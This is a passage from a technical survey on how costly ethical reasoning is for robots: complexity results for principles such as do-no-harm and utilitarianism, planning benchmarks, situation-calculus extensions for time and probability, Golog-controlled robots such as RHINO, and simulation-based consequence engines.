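There are now 1,000 possible moves. The choice of what to carry can be a separate statement with 10 × 20 = 200 instances, so 1,200 instances replace 500,000. Both versions describe the same behaviour. A measured running time therefore depends on the programmer's skill as well as the difficulty of the problem.

Missing knowledge multiplies the number of instances again if the program lists accessible situations explicitly, as the sensing car program does. A logical description can cover all of these situations by leaving the unknown facts unstated, but an explicit list needs 1,024 situations for ten unknown true-or-false facts. If the robot's position could differ between situations, a fluent for its position over 50 places and 20 steps grows from 1,000 instances to 1,024,000.

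The horizon also affects the verdict. A program limited to 20 steps may find no permissible plan even though one with 21 steps exists. Worse, if a plan leaves a pan on a lit stove at step 20 and the fire would start at step 25, the plan passes a test for new harm because the program stops before the fire. The designer can add steps in which the robot does nothing and the consequences play out, but has to guess how many are enough.

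Some planners now avoid grounding by working directly with first-order descriptions, but Claßen and Liu note that these planners still assume a finite set of objects. In 2026 they found that concrete implementations and benchmarks were lacking for systems that use more of the situation calculus while remaining decidable. Published timings are therefore a poor guide to how long prediction will take in such systems. The times that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report for trolley problems cover only two small scenarios, too few to show how the time grows. To find out whether prediction will be fast enough, a designer has to measure it on the robot's own axioms, increasing the number of objects, the length of the history and the number of unknown facts separately, because each can have little effect up to some point and then dominate the running time.

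## The cost of judging a plan and of finding a permissible one

Judging a plan might still take a long time when the principle requires comparing it with alternatives, even if a robot could predict the effects of every action instantly. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) calls such evaluations global and notes that they need an extra layer to represent the alternatives, whereas a program can make a local evaluation while still working out a decision's consequences.

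In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel worked out how hard it is to judge a plan under each of six ethical principles. They assume that the robot knows the initial state and exactly what each action does. Simulating one plan then takes only polynomial time, so any remaining difficulty comes from the principle.

Their planning language describes the world with variables that each take finitely many values. Actions have preconditions and effects, and events outside the agent's control happen at fixed times. The designer gives every action and fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad. A plan's utility is again the sum of the numbers given to the facts that are true at the end.

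### The trolley switch

The trolley problem is small enough to work through by hand. A runaway tram is heading for five people on the right-hand track. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down the left-hand track, where it will kill one man. The model has a single action, `pull`, and an event, `advance`, which happens at times 1 and 2. At time 1 the tram moves onto the track the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The five people together count for 5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the man counts for 1 or −1. Pulling the lever has a utility of 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing has 1 − 5 = −4, so utilitarianism permits only pulling.

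The do-no-harm principle forbids the agent from causing harm. A plan is permissible if every harmful fact that is true at the end would still have been true no matter which of its actions the agent had left out. The checker first simulates `[pull]`, which ends with one harmful fact, the man's death. It then simulates the plan without `pull`, and the tram kills the five but the man lives. Leaving out the action avoided the man's death, so pulling the lever is impermissible. Doing nothing ends with five deaths, but the principle permits it because an empty plan has no actions to leave out.

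To find what a longer plan caused, the checker may have to test leaving out every subset of its actions, and a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets. Suppose a robot puts two crates in front of a fire exit, and either crate alone would block it. The exit stays blocked if only one crate is left out, so the checker has to leave out both to detect that the robot's actions caused the harm. Leaving out every action can also miss an effect. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, leaving out one press changes whether the lamp ends up on, but leaving out both doesn't. If an omission makes a later action impossible, the simulation skips that action too and continues with the rest of the plan.

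This definition counts only the harms that exist when the plan ends, so it permits a robot to break a vase and then repair it, unless the designer adds a fact that records the breakage. It forbids a robot from mopping up a dangerous spill and then spilling the same liquid again, even though the floor ends up no worse than it started, because the floor would have been dry without the second spill.

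### What the checker has to search

| Principle | What would show that a plan is impermissible | Complexity of judging a given plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | a morally bad action in the plan | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | a set of actions whose omission avoids a harm | co-NP-complete |
| No instrumental harm | a set of harmful effects whose removal makes a goal fail | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | the same, or failing one of four quick checks | co-NP-complete |
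| Asimovian principle | any possible plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | any possible plan that ends with a higher utility | PSPACE-complete |

Deontology is easy here because the designer has already labelled every action. A checker can read the labels of a 22-action plan in 22 steps, without examining the consequences. According to Stenseke, Lindner's group reached the same result for a version of deontology that judges goals, in an extended analysis published in 2020.

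Under do-no-harm, the evidence against a plan is one harm and one set of omitted actions, and a checker can confirm it with a single simulation. This puts the problem in co-NP. To prove that it is also co-NP-hard, Lindner and colleagues turn satisfiability (SAT) into a question about harm. Imagine a plan that begins by turning on twenty switches, one action for each. By leaving out some of these actions, the checker can produce any of the 1,048,576 possible settings. Later actions test the setting against a list of conditions and remove a harm if all the conditions hold, and the last action brings the harm back. The robot could have avoided the harm by leaving something out exactly when some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. (In the printed proof, the step that should remove the harm sets the variable to its harmful value. This is presumably a misprint, since the argument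 works with the opposite value.)

The ban on instrumental harm permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. To test this, the checker removes the harmful effects from the plan's actions, keeps their other effects, and checks whether the plan still achieves its goal. If the agent stops the tram by pushing a man into its path, removing the man's death lets the tram kill the five, so his death is a means. Pulling the lever passes the test because the death of the man on the side track does not help save the five.

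However, the result depends on how the designer writes the model. The test removes effects only from the agent's own actions, and in the lever case the event `advance` kills the man. If the side track looped back towards the five, and they survived only because the man's body stopped the tram, the test would still count his death as a side effect because an event causes it, even though the rescue depends on it.

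The doctrine of double effect adds four conditions on the actions, the goal and the final utility, which a program can check in one pass. In the trolley problem, pulling the lever satisfies all four, but pushing the man violates two because the designer labelled pushing as bad and the man's death is a means to the goal.

The Asimovian principle is the harm avoidance test, except that it compares the plan with everything the robot could do instead of with a given list. In the trolley problem, neither pulling the lever nor standing still passes, because each avoids a death that the other allows. To check a plan, a program has to run a planner for every harm in the final state to find out whether the robot could have avoided it. Utilitarianism likewise requires knowing whether the robot could have reached a better state. Under both principles, the evidence against a plan is another plan, which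 may be exponentially long, as it is for the row of switches that the robot can flip only in a certain order.

Judging a plan under utilitarianism is PSPACE-hard. The proof adds two actions to an arbitrary planning problem, each of which earns one point. The first is available at the start, and the second only after the robot has solved the original problem. The plan that takes only the first action is optimal only if the original problem has no solution, so judging this one-step plan is as hard as solving any planning problem. Under do-no-harm, by contrast, judging a one-step plan never takes more than two simulations.

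Lindner and colleagues also prove that every plan the Asimovian principle permits is permissible under do-no-harm. A reasoner can therefore check do-no-harm first. If leaving out some of the plan's actions would have avoided a harm, the plan violates both principles, and the reasoner doesn't need to run a planner.

### Counting the alternatives

Utilitarianism looks far easier if the input is a list of plans, as in the formulas of Limarga and colleagues. A program scores each plan and keeps the best, so the time is proportional to the length of the list. But the list may be very long. If a robot can use each of n actions at most once, in any order, the number of non-empty plans is

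n + n(n − 1) + n(n − 1)(n − 2) + … + n!

The first term counts the plans with one action, the second those with two, and so on. For the robot in the burning building, the sum is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

| Actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters | Time to check every order at one millisecond per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 0.015 seconds |
| 5 | 31 | 325 | 0.3 seconds |
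| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | 2 hours 44 minutes |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 3.55 trillion | about 113 years |

The order of actions usually matters in ethics, as it does in the burning building. Limiting the length of plans reduces the number of possible plans. If no action is repeated, a robot with n available actions has n² plans of one or two steps, so a robot with ten actions has only 100. Allowing repetition increases the number, and the same robot then has more than 11 billion plans of up to ten steps.

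A good planner avoids listing all of these, but no ethical principle makes planning easier in the worst case. If nothing in a domain is harmful or forbidden and all outcomes are equally good, every plan passes all the tests except double effect, which requires something good in the goal. Finding a permissible plan is then the same problem as finding any plan, which is PSPACE-complete. So even though deontology makes a plan easy to judge, finding a permissible one can still be hard. A planner can delete the forbidden actions before it starts, which may reduce the search considerably or may leave only a long and awkward route to the goal.

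### Planning with ranked values

Ranking values avoids having to set numerical trade-offs between them, and it also affects how much computation is needed. Umberto Grandi, Emiliano Lorini and Timothy Parker study planning for agents whose values are ranked formulas of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences. A designer can use it to write "the fire exit is never blocked" or "whenever a patient calls, the robot eventually answers". Such values apply to the whole course of a plan as well as its final state.

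Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time. A program checks each formula along each plan's sequence of states, then finds the highest-ranked value on which the plans differ. Showing that no better plan exists is harder. If plan length is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, a program can check a proposed better plan in polynomial time, so the problem is in co-NP. Without a limit on length, the problem is as hard as planning in general.

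If each rank contains one value, a planner can find the best plan by working down the list. It first checks whether any plan reaches the goal and satisfies the top value. If one does, it adds that value to the goal; otherwise, it drops the value. It then repeats this for each remaining value. Five ranked values require at most five checks and a final run to produce the plan, so ranking multiplies the computation needed for planning without moving the problem into a harder complexity class.

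Mistaking a timeout for proof that no plan satisfies a value is especially harmful in this procedure. If the top value is that nobody gets hurt and the planner runs out of time looking for a plan that satisfies it, the program drops that value and optimizes for lower ones.

### Why analyses of the same theory disagree

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, ranked ethical theories differently from Lindner and colleagues. Reynolds found that hedonism is less complex than consequentialism and deontology, which belong to equivalent complexity classes and need exponential time in the worst case. Lindner's group found that deontology takes linear time and that utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, is PSPACE-complete.

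These results don't contradict each other, because complexity belongs to a problem with a specified input and output, and the name "deontology" specifies neither. Lindner and colleagues give the checker a moral label for every action, which it only has to read. Reynolds defines a condition that an action must satisfy under each theory and analyses the time needed to meet it. For example, a robot can check the duty "never leave a patient without a way to call for help" in one step if each action is labelled, but otherwise it has to work out whether moving a table will put the call button out of reach, which is a question about consequences.

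Stenseke similarly argues that a machine can follow rules in constant time if it has a table storing the right action for every possible input. The difficulty then lies in finding those actions beforehand and having enough memory to store them. With only twenty relevant yes-or-no facts, the table needs 1,048,576 entries.

Stenseke also analyses the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. An agent that checks n actions against p preferences of its own takes time proportional to n × p. If it instead considers p preferences of each of o other people, the time is proportional to n × p × o. For ten actions, twenty preferences and thirty people, this is 6,000 checks instead of 200. The difference matters little on a modern processor, and finding out what the thirty people want is harder than running the checks.

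Uncertainty is a larger source of complexity in Stenseke's survey. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables influence which others, with probabilities attached. Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. Choosing actions when the agent can observe only part of its surroundings is PSPACE-complete if the process has a fixed end, and undecidable if it can go on forever. These results apply to any theory that considers an action's probable effects, including a deontological theory with a duty not to endanger people. Complexity results that assume perfect information, like those of Lindner and colleagues, therefore cover only part of the computation a robot would need to do in a real kitchen.

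### The Sokoban benchmark

In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, Benninger (2018) measured running times for do-no-harm. The tests used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added cats, which die if the player walks or pushes a crate onto them, and railway tracks, where a train crashes if it hits a crate. Dead cats and train crashes counted as harms.

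The planner was a modified version of Fast Downward, a widely used planning system. It searched with A\*, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. Benninger's main change was to add a moral penalty to this sum for every harm that the player could have avoided by leaving out some of the actions so far. The planner couldn't just discard these partial plans, because do-no-harm allows a later action to undo a harm.

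Benninger compared ordinary A\* with five moral versions on four puzzles, limiting each run to one hour. Each version ran once with a standard heuristic for estimating the remaining cost and once without useful guidance. The table gives both search times for each version on three of the puzzles, with the lengths of the permissible plans at the top.

| Version | Problem 2: 9 actions, one unavoidable crash | Problem 3: 22 actions, no unavoidable harm | Problem 4: 22 actions, one unavoidable crash |
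|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A\*, ignoring harm | 0.001 and 0.001 s | 0.003 and 0.001 s | 0.003 and 0.001 s |
| Count all avoidable harms at every step | 0.767 and 4.400 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| The same, storing the end states of subsets for reuse | 0.312 and 8.143 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Stop counting at the first avoidable harm | 0.679 and 3.523 s | 0.254 and 0.321 s | over 1 hour |
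| Count harms regardless of cause, then check finished plans | 0.039 and 0.037 s | 0.213 and 0.168 s | 775 and 744 s |
| Check finished plans only | 0.040 and 0.035 s | 0.629 and 0.216 s | 809 and 851 s |

Ordinary A\* was fast because a short plan was easy to find. In Problems 3 and 4, its plan reached the goal in five actions and killed the cat on the way.

Problems 3 and 4 have permissible plans of the same length, but the versions that finished both took over a thousand times longer on Problem 4. In Problem 3 the permissible plan ends with the cat alive and no crash, so there is no harm to explain and the checker stops before trying any subsets of the plan's actions. In Problem 4 the train crashes at time step 1 whatever the player does. To establish that the player didn't cause the crash, the checker has to confirm that it happens under every subset. A plan with 22 actions has 2²² =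 4,194,304 subsets.

The checker can also stop early on a bad plan. It tries the empty subset first, and if doing nothing would have avoided the harm, it rejects the plan after one simulation. This is why the version that checks only finished plans could complete a run of Problem 4 in which it considered 4,674 of them. Almost all of the time probably went on the single plan that passed. Dividing the times by the number of subsets gives roughly 0.2 milliseconds per subset, and each additional action doubles the total time. At that rate, a 30-action plan would take more than two days, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle plans only about ten actions longer in the same time.

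The versions without both exits did badly even on Problem 3. One of them stores the states that the subsets lead to so it doesn't have to simulate each subset from the beginning, but this reuse mattered less than a small test at the start. Benninger thinks this version was slow because it still worked through all the subsets when no harmful fact was present.

These times come from a domain model that can lead to wrong verdicts. Fast Downward turns "move right" into a separate action for each square, such as "move right from square 1 to square 2". If the checker leaves out the player's first move, the player is on the wrong square for the second, so the simulation skips that move too, and often most of the rest of the plan. The checker can then miss a subset of actions whose omission would have avoided the harm, and permit a plan that do-no-harm forbids. Benninger rewrote the domain to fix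 this, but translating even a small puzzle into the planner's internal form took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, so the benchmark used the original version.

The more recent *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) tests different principles. Its planner handles uncertain outcomes and several moral theories at once, including egoism, altruism, an absolute ban on stealing, and a rule that allows stealing with compensation. Running times, averaged over five runs of each configuration, tended to rise with the number of moral considerations. The absolute rules took little time to process because a yes or no passes quickly from later states to earlier ones. The test problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and in one configuration the planner had to examine 271 of them, or 95 per cent. That is practical at this size, but would be infeasible if the planner had to examine the same share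 of a domain with billions of states.

### When the worst case matters

Benninger's two 22-action puzzles illustrate how much harder the worst case can be than other inputs of similar size. Designers can avoid the worst case in several ways, but most of them change what the robot can get right.

One way to reduce the cost is to keep the domain small. A ten-action plan has 1,024 subsets, and checking all of them would take about 0.2 seconds at Benninger's rate. However, a smaller model may omit the harm. In the trolley problem, do-no-harm permits pulling the lever if the model leaves out the man on the side track. Shortening the planning horizon causes a similar problem for utilitarianism. Lindner and colleagues point out that a plan may need an early step that lowers utility to achieve much more later, and a robot that compares only two-step plans cannot take that later gain into account.

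Exploiting the structure of a problem can save time without losing accuracy. Stenseke notes that many NP-hard problems need exponential time in only one part of the input. In Problem 4 that part could be tiny. The crash happens at time step 1, so if the player can't undo it later, only the actions before it can make a difference. A checker that took timing into account could ignore the rest of the plan and try a handful of subsets instead of four million. Benninger also suggests merging subsets that lead to the same state. Neither method would help with a plan in which all 22 actions interact.

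Heuristics also preserve accuracy if the program still checks the finished plan exactly, but a heuristic designed for ordinary planning may guide the search toward impermissible plans. In Problem 4, the planner that checked only finished plans produced 5,619 of them with the standard heuristic before it found a permissible one, compared with 4,674 when it had no useful guidance. The heuristic kept favouring the short route, which went over the cat, because its estimate did not account for the harm.

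Approximation gives up accuracy more directly. Counting harms regardless of who caused them guided Benninger's search well, because the unavoidable crash added the same penalty to nearly every partial plan. As the final test, it would have rejected every plan in Problem 4, because they all end with a crashed train.

A less drastic approximation would simulate the plan without any of its actions, then without each single action, then without each pair. For 22 actions this takes 1 + 22 + 231 = 254 simulations, or about a twentieth of a second at Benninger's rate. It would catch the robot that blocked a fire exit with two crates, but not one that moves away a bin blocking the exit and then puts three crates there. Leaving out one or two crates doesn't clear the exit, and doing nothing leaves the bin in the way. The exit is clear only if the robot moves the bin and places none of the crates,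 and the check doesn't simulate that case, so it would permit the plan.

For utilitarianism, an approximation might guarantee a result within 10 per cent of the best. Stenseke points out that somebody then has to justify the shortfall. If the best plan rescues 200 people, a plan that rescues 180 meets the standard, and it is hard to see why the other 20 should accept that. For some problems, even this kind of guarantee is infeasible.

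Switching to a principle that takes less computation changes the moral criteria for judging a plan. If the tram is heading for the one man and pulling the lever would send it towards the five, the deontological test permits pulling, which causes four more deaths, because the label on `pull` is still neutral. The designer could label the action differently in each situation, but the program would then have to predict the consequences before choosing the label. Do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever here, but in the original case it lets the robot stand by while five people die.

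A designer can combine the tests, running the fast ones first and searching the subsets only if a plan passes them. A single subset that avoids a harm proves that the plan is impermissible, but the search can't rule out a violation until it has tested every subset. A do-no-harm checker that runs out of time can therefore report a violation it has already found, but it can't report that the plan is permissible.

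## Connecting logical reasoning to sensors and motion

An ethical reasoner starts from facts such as "a pedestrian is ahead" and ends with an action such as "swerve". Other software has to extract the facts from camera images and turn the action into steering. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes the whole chain, in which sensors produce data, a program reduces the data to logical facts, the reasoner makes a choice, a control system executes the command, and something happens in the real world. Even good reasoning can't correct errors in the facts it starts from or in how the command is executed.

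### From a camera image to a steering command

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when a pedestrian steps into the road 17 metres ahead. (All figures here are illustrative.) The car's camera takes thirty images a second. A neural network marks the regions of each image that may contain a person and gives each region a score. The pedestrian's region might score 0.62 in one image, 0.83 in the next and 0.41 in the third, where a lamp post hides part of the body. A tracking program matches the regions across images as a single object and estimates its speed and its position, 17 metres away, give or take a metre.

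The reasoner can't use these numbers directly because the fluent Ahead(p, s) has to be either true or false, so a designer writes a rule to set its value. The fluent might be true if the average score over three images is at least 0.6 and the object is in the strip of road that the car will cover in the next two seconds. Here the average is 0.62, so the fluent is true and the reasoner treats the pedestrian as being ahead. With a threshold of 0.65, the fluent would be false and the reasoner would not take harm to the pedestrian into account.

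Suppose the reasoner permits both braking and swerving. If the car brakes, lower layers adjust the pressure at each wheel many times a second to keep the wheels from locking. The stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops after 16.2 metres, less than a metre from the pedestrian. On a wet road that allows only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 20.2 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 22 kilometres per hour.

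If the car swerves, a trajectory planner computes a curved path and a steering controller follows it. Moving two metres sideways takes about 1.15 seconds if the tyres can provide a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and the car travels 16 metres forward in that time. For much of the manoeuvre it straddles two lanes, and neither s nor do(swerve, s) describes that position.

The basic situation calculus leaves out most of what decides this case:

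- duration, since braking takes about two seconds;
- continuous position, since less than a metre separates a safe stop from a collision;
- sensor noise, since the scores vary from one image to the next;
- failed actions, since braking on a wet road doesn't have the effect that the axiom promises;
- outside events, since the pedestrian may jump back.

### Adding time and continuous motion

Ray Reiter's extension of the situation calculus gives every action a time. Braking becomes two instantaneous actions, startBrake(t) and endBrake(t), and the fluent Braking is true between them. Quantities that change continuously become functions of time. If the car is at x₀ and moving at v₀ when it starts braking at time t₀, its position until it stops is

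x(t, s) = x₀ + v₀(t − t₀) − ½a(t − t₀)²

The reasoner can now calculate whether the car reaches the pedestrian before it stops, instead of relying on an axiom that braking prevents a collision. Reiter also introduced natural actions, which occur as soon as physical conditions cause them. A collision, for example, happens when two objects reach the same place, whether or not anybody chose it. To predict what follows from an action, the reasoner finds the earliest natural action, updates the situation and repeats.

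Reasoning about motion adds an equation-solving problem to every step. With twenty moving objects, there are 190 pairs that might collide. If all the constraints are linear, a program can solve them in polynomial time. Constraints with squares, as in the braking formula, are still decidable, but general methods can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If the formulas may also contain sines, which describe turning, no algorithm can decide every question. Practical systems therefore tend to calculate positions at small time steps and accept some error.

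The robot's components also need time to get ready. In *Portable High-level Agent Programming with golog++*, Mataré, Viehmann and colleagues give the example of a camera that has to be on two seconds before a scan. Writing such details into the action theory would enlarge the planner's search. They describe an alternative that keeps the details in a separate hardware model and links it to the plan with temporal constraints.

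### Adding probability

Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Hector Levesque extended the situation calculus to noisy sensors in the 1990s by giving every accessible situation a weight. The agent's degree of belief in a sentence is the total weight of the accessible situations where it is true, divided by the total weight of all accessible situations. When a sensor gives a reading, the agent multiplies each situation's weight by the probability of getting that reading in that situation.

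Suppose the car's detector reports a person in 95 per cent of images that contain one and in 1 per cent of those that don't. If the car's initial degree of belief that someone is ahead is 1 per cent, one positive report raises it to 49 per cent and a second raises it to 99 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. A life-size figure on an advertisement may cause a false report in every image.

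RHINO, a robot that guided visitors round the Deutsches Museum in Bonn in the 1990s, used the same arithmetic to estimate its own location. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1998), in *The Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot*, report that people often lined up in front of the robot, and that the standard method would eventually have interpreted the line as a wall. They added a filter that ignored most readings that made the robot less certain of its location. In practice, this removed the laser readings that came from people. The filter was sensible for finding the robot's position, but an ethical reasoner given the same filtered data might conclude that the room was empty.

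Probability also adds a lot of computation, because each reading may change the weight of every accessible situation. For continuous quantities such as position, sums over situations become integrals. Robots often approximate the integrals with random samples, which works well for likely outcomes but can miss rare ones. If a plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, a set of 1,000 samples will contain no deaths about 90 per cent of the time.

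A similar method handles actions that may fail. The designer lists the possible outcomes of each action with their probabilities, and the reasoner considers all of them. If every action has two possible outcomes, a ten-action plan has 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes.

The reasoner still needs a rule for turning a degree of belief into a decision. After the museum visit, RHINO's developers added such a rule for obstacles that its sensors couldn't detect, such as glass cases. The robot calculated their distance from its map and its estimated location, then used a figure that was 99 per cent certain to be lower than the true distance. The collision-avoidance program could treat this figure like any other distance reading. Choosing 99 per cent was a human decision about acceptable risk, although it looks like a technical setting.

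### Acting before the plan is complete

A Golog interpreter finds a complete run of the program before the robot moves. IndiGolog, a later language in the same family, can instead choose one step, execute it, read the sensors, record any outside events and continue. Two relations define this behaviour. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) means that program δ can take one step from situation s to s′, leaving δ′ to execute, and Final(δ, s) means that δ may stop in s.

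Choosing a single step takes little computation, but the robot can't undo the step after taking it. A robot that runs the earlier vase-and-spoon program this way may drop the vase before reaching the test for breakage. To prevent this, IndiGolog has a search operator, Σ. When running Σ(δ), the interpreter takes a step only after it has found a way to complete δ from that step onward.

The programmer decides how much of the program to put inside Σ. A block inside Σ with k two-way choices has up to 2ᵏ runs to search, and each yes-or-no sensor reading in the block can double the number of cases. Outside the block, the robot chooses without checking what will follow. The search won't find a harm that occurs even one action after the block ends.

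Even a thorough search relies on the axioms being accurate, so an execution monitor has to compare their predictions with what happens. This comparison can be quick, especially if the robot has used regression to compute in advance the conditions under which its plan is harmless. Replanning takes much longer because the robot has to repeat the search and check the new plan against its ethical rules. Benninger's do-no-harm checker took over twelve minutes on a puzzle with a 22-action solution, which is too slow for a robot that replans every few seconds.

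### Golog programs on physical robots

RHINO shows how little of a robot's behaviour a Golog program may control. Over six days the robot guided hundreds of museum visitors, using about 25 software modules on six computers. Golog turned a request such as "give tour number three" into a sequence of steps such as "move to exhibit five" and "play message seventeen". A companion program, GOLEX, supplied the run-time component. Other modules did the rest:

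| Task left to other modules | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Estimating the robot's location | error below 15 centimetres at 118 reference points |
| Updating the map when people moved stools or blocked passages | in real time |
| Finding a path to the next exhibit | usually under one second for the best path |
| Avoiding collisions | new speed and direction four times a second |

The University of Bonn's project page presents this division as an advantage because Golog's users don't have to worry about how the robot carries out an action. But it also meant that the safety of people near a 300-pound machine moving at walking speed depended on modules that the logical program didn't describe. An ethical reasoner attached only to Golog could have assessed the choice of the next exhibit, but not how close the robot came to a child on the way.

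ReadyLog, a later dialect, added planning with probabilities and rewards, and controlled football robots in the RoboCup competition and domestic service robots. The more recent golog++ separates the language from its interpreter, which is currently ReadyLog. In *GOLOG++ Hits the (Right) Spot* (2024), Kirsch, Pawar and colleagues connected golog++ to Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot to which they had added an arm. The robot's task was to stack three blocks.

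Spot first looks for a printed marker on each block. A lower-level program returns the block's location, and golog++ stores it in a fluent. Each sensing action can return only one value, so it gives no measure of how certain the location is. The planner then chooses a block and a destination for each move, looking at most eight steps ahead. Three blocks and six destinations give 18 combinations, of which the preconditions allow six at the start. Separate programs move the arm and report whether each action succeeded, failed or was cancelled, and the programmer can specify a reaction to each result. External messages can also change fluents. Spot's own software kept control of the motors, even at the lowest level Kirsch and colleagues could access.

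*Logical Robots* (2026) presents a platform in which rules written in the logic programming language Logica convert simulated radar readings directly into motor commands. For example, one rule might select the nearest beacon, and another might compute a steering correction as a weighted average. The same language handles both planning and reactive control, but so far only for simulated robots.

Most recent work uses language models to write the high-level program. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes one by Ouyang and colleagues (2025) that turns plans for a four-legged robot into code. The code calls skills that the robot learned through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In tests by Fu and colleagues (2026), models did worse as designers removed higher-level building blocks. No model that wrote its program in one pass matched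 the human-written programs, which averaged 88.5 per cent. The choice of model also matters. A system by Chu and colleagues (2026) scored 72.5 per cent with Claude Opus 5 on two altered versions of a robot benchmark, but 24.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.

The division of labour is therefore much the same as in the museum, with a readable program running on top of separate controllers. Unlike a Golog program, though, a model-written script usually comes without an action theory that predicts its effects, so an ethical reasoner could read the whole script and still have no axioms for working out whether anyone will get hurt.

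### Inside the planner or in front of the motors

An ethical reasoner built into the planner influences the search from the start. With Claßen and Delgrande's running total of violations, for example, the planner can look for a better plan instead of just rejecting a bad one. However, the reasoner then covers only behaviour that the planner chooses. RHINO's collision-avoidance module, for instance, could change the robot's course four times a second without going through Golog.

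A filter checks the system's decisions before they are executed. The best-known example is the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. According to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. The governor intercepts any command that involves lethal force, gathers evidence about the situation in logical form, and checks the command against prohibitions and obligations based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the command violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled, the governor blocks it. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralize the target with the least collateral damage.

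Engineers can test a filter separately from the rest of the robot, and it can check any command routed through it, whatever the source. But it can only veto commands, which isn't always enough. If a car's controller proposes only driving straight on, the filter can reject the proposal but can't suggest braking. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), therefore argues that an ethical layer should be able to generate its own actions when inaction would allow harm.

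### Simulating the consequences

A reasoner can get its predictions from a simulator instead of logical axioms. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) calls this design a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, simulates each possible next action, scores the results and passes the scores to the part of the controller that selects actions. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), the simulator contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and an exact copy of its controller. The simulator can therefore predict how lower layers such as obstacle avoidance will react. An action theory normally leaves these reactions out.

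Winfield and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. They rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right and collide with the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects those least dangerous for the person, which in this case means the collision.

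The experiments used small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for the person. The engine ran every half second and its simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so each run could cover 300 seconds of simulated movement. Winfield and colleagues used this to simulate about thirty possible actions for ten seconds each. Simulating twice as far ahead would have halved the number of actions. Ten seconds was enough for these robots, which moved at most a metre in that time.

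When only one "person" was in danger, the robot rescued it in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second, equally close to the hole. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) explains that the robot had time to save one but "sometimes dithers". It started towards one, then turned towards the other when the next simulation gave a different result. Noise contributed to the successful runs, because small differences in timing sometimes made the engine detect one danger first. A robot that replans often therefore needs some way to stick with a choice that is good enough.

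Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two humanoid NAO robots to test whether one of them would rank protecting itself, obeying orders and protecting the other as Asimov's laws require. The robot enforced its highest-scoring option only if that option beat the next best by at least 0.2.

Bremner and colleagues kept the simulator but replaced the single score with explicit rules. The rules compare options first by danger to the person, then by obedience to any order, then by danger to the robot. If every option the controller suggests leaves the person in danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the person.

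| System | Looks ahead | Update rate | Options simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues | 10 seconds | about 2 per second | about 30 | every single rescue succeeded; at least one rescue in 19 of 33 dilemma runs |
| Vanderelst and Winfield | to the end of each path | about 1 per second | at most 5 | behaved as Asimov's laws require in four experiments |
| Bremner and colleagues | to the end of each path | about 1 per second | 2, or 5 if the person is in danger | behaved as the rules require in five demonstrations |

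These results show that the design can work under easy conditions. In the trials by Bremner and colleagues, the robot standing in for a person moved only about two centimetres in the second between updates. A pedestrian covers well over a metre in a second, and a car in town about fourteen. The simulator also modelled people as walking in a straight line towards an object without knowing which objects are dangerous.

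Bremner and colleagues report, however, that errors in the simulated travel times made the robot reach the other robot from the side instead of meeting it on its path, though frequent replanning compensated for this. Interception improved when they added a rule that prefers points where the robot would arrive early and wait, if the person is still far from danger. With this margin, the system can allow for simulation errors without calculating their probabilities.

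### Perception and the value of explicit rules

In these experiments, the most difficult facts came from outside the robot. Overhead cameras tracked everyone's position, and the programmers told the robot where the danger was. The 2014 simulator also ran outside the robot, on a separate laptop. Arkin and colleagues say a major assumption of their research is that a weapon can identify targets accurately, and their test scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. According to Dennis and Fisher, the other case studies they examined also used very simple methods for interpreting evidence, or supplied it in a suitable form.

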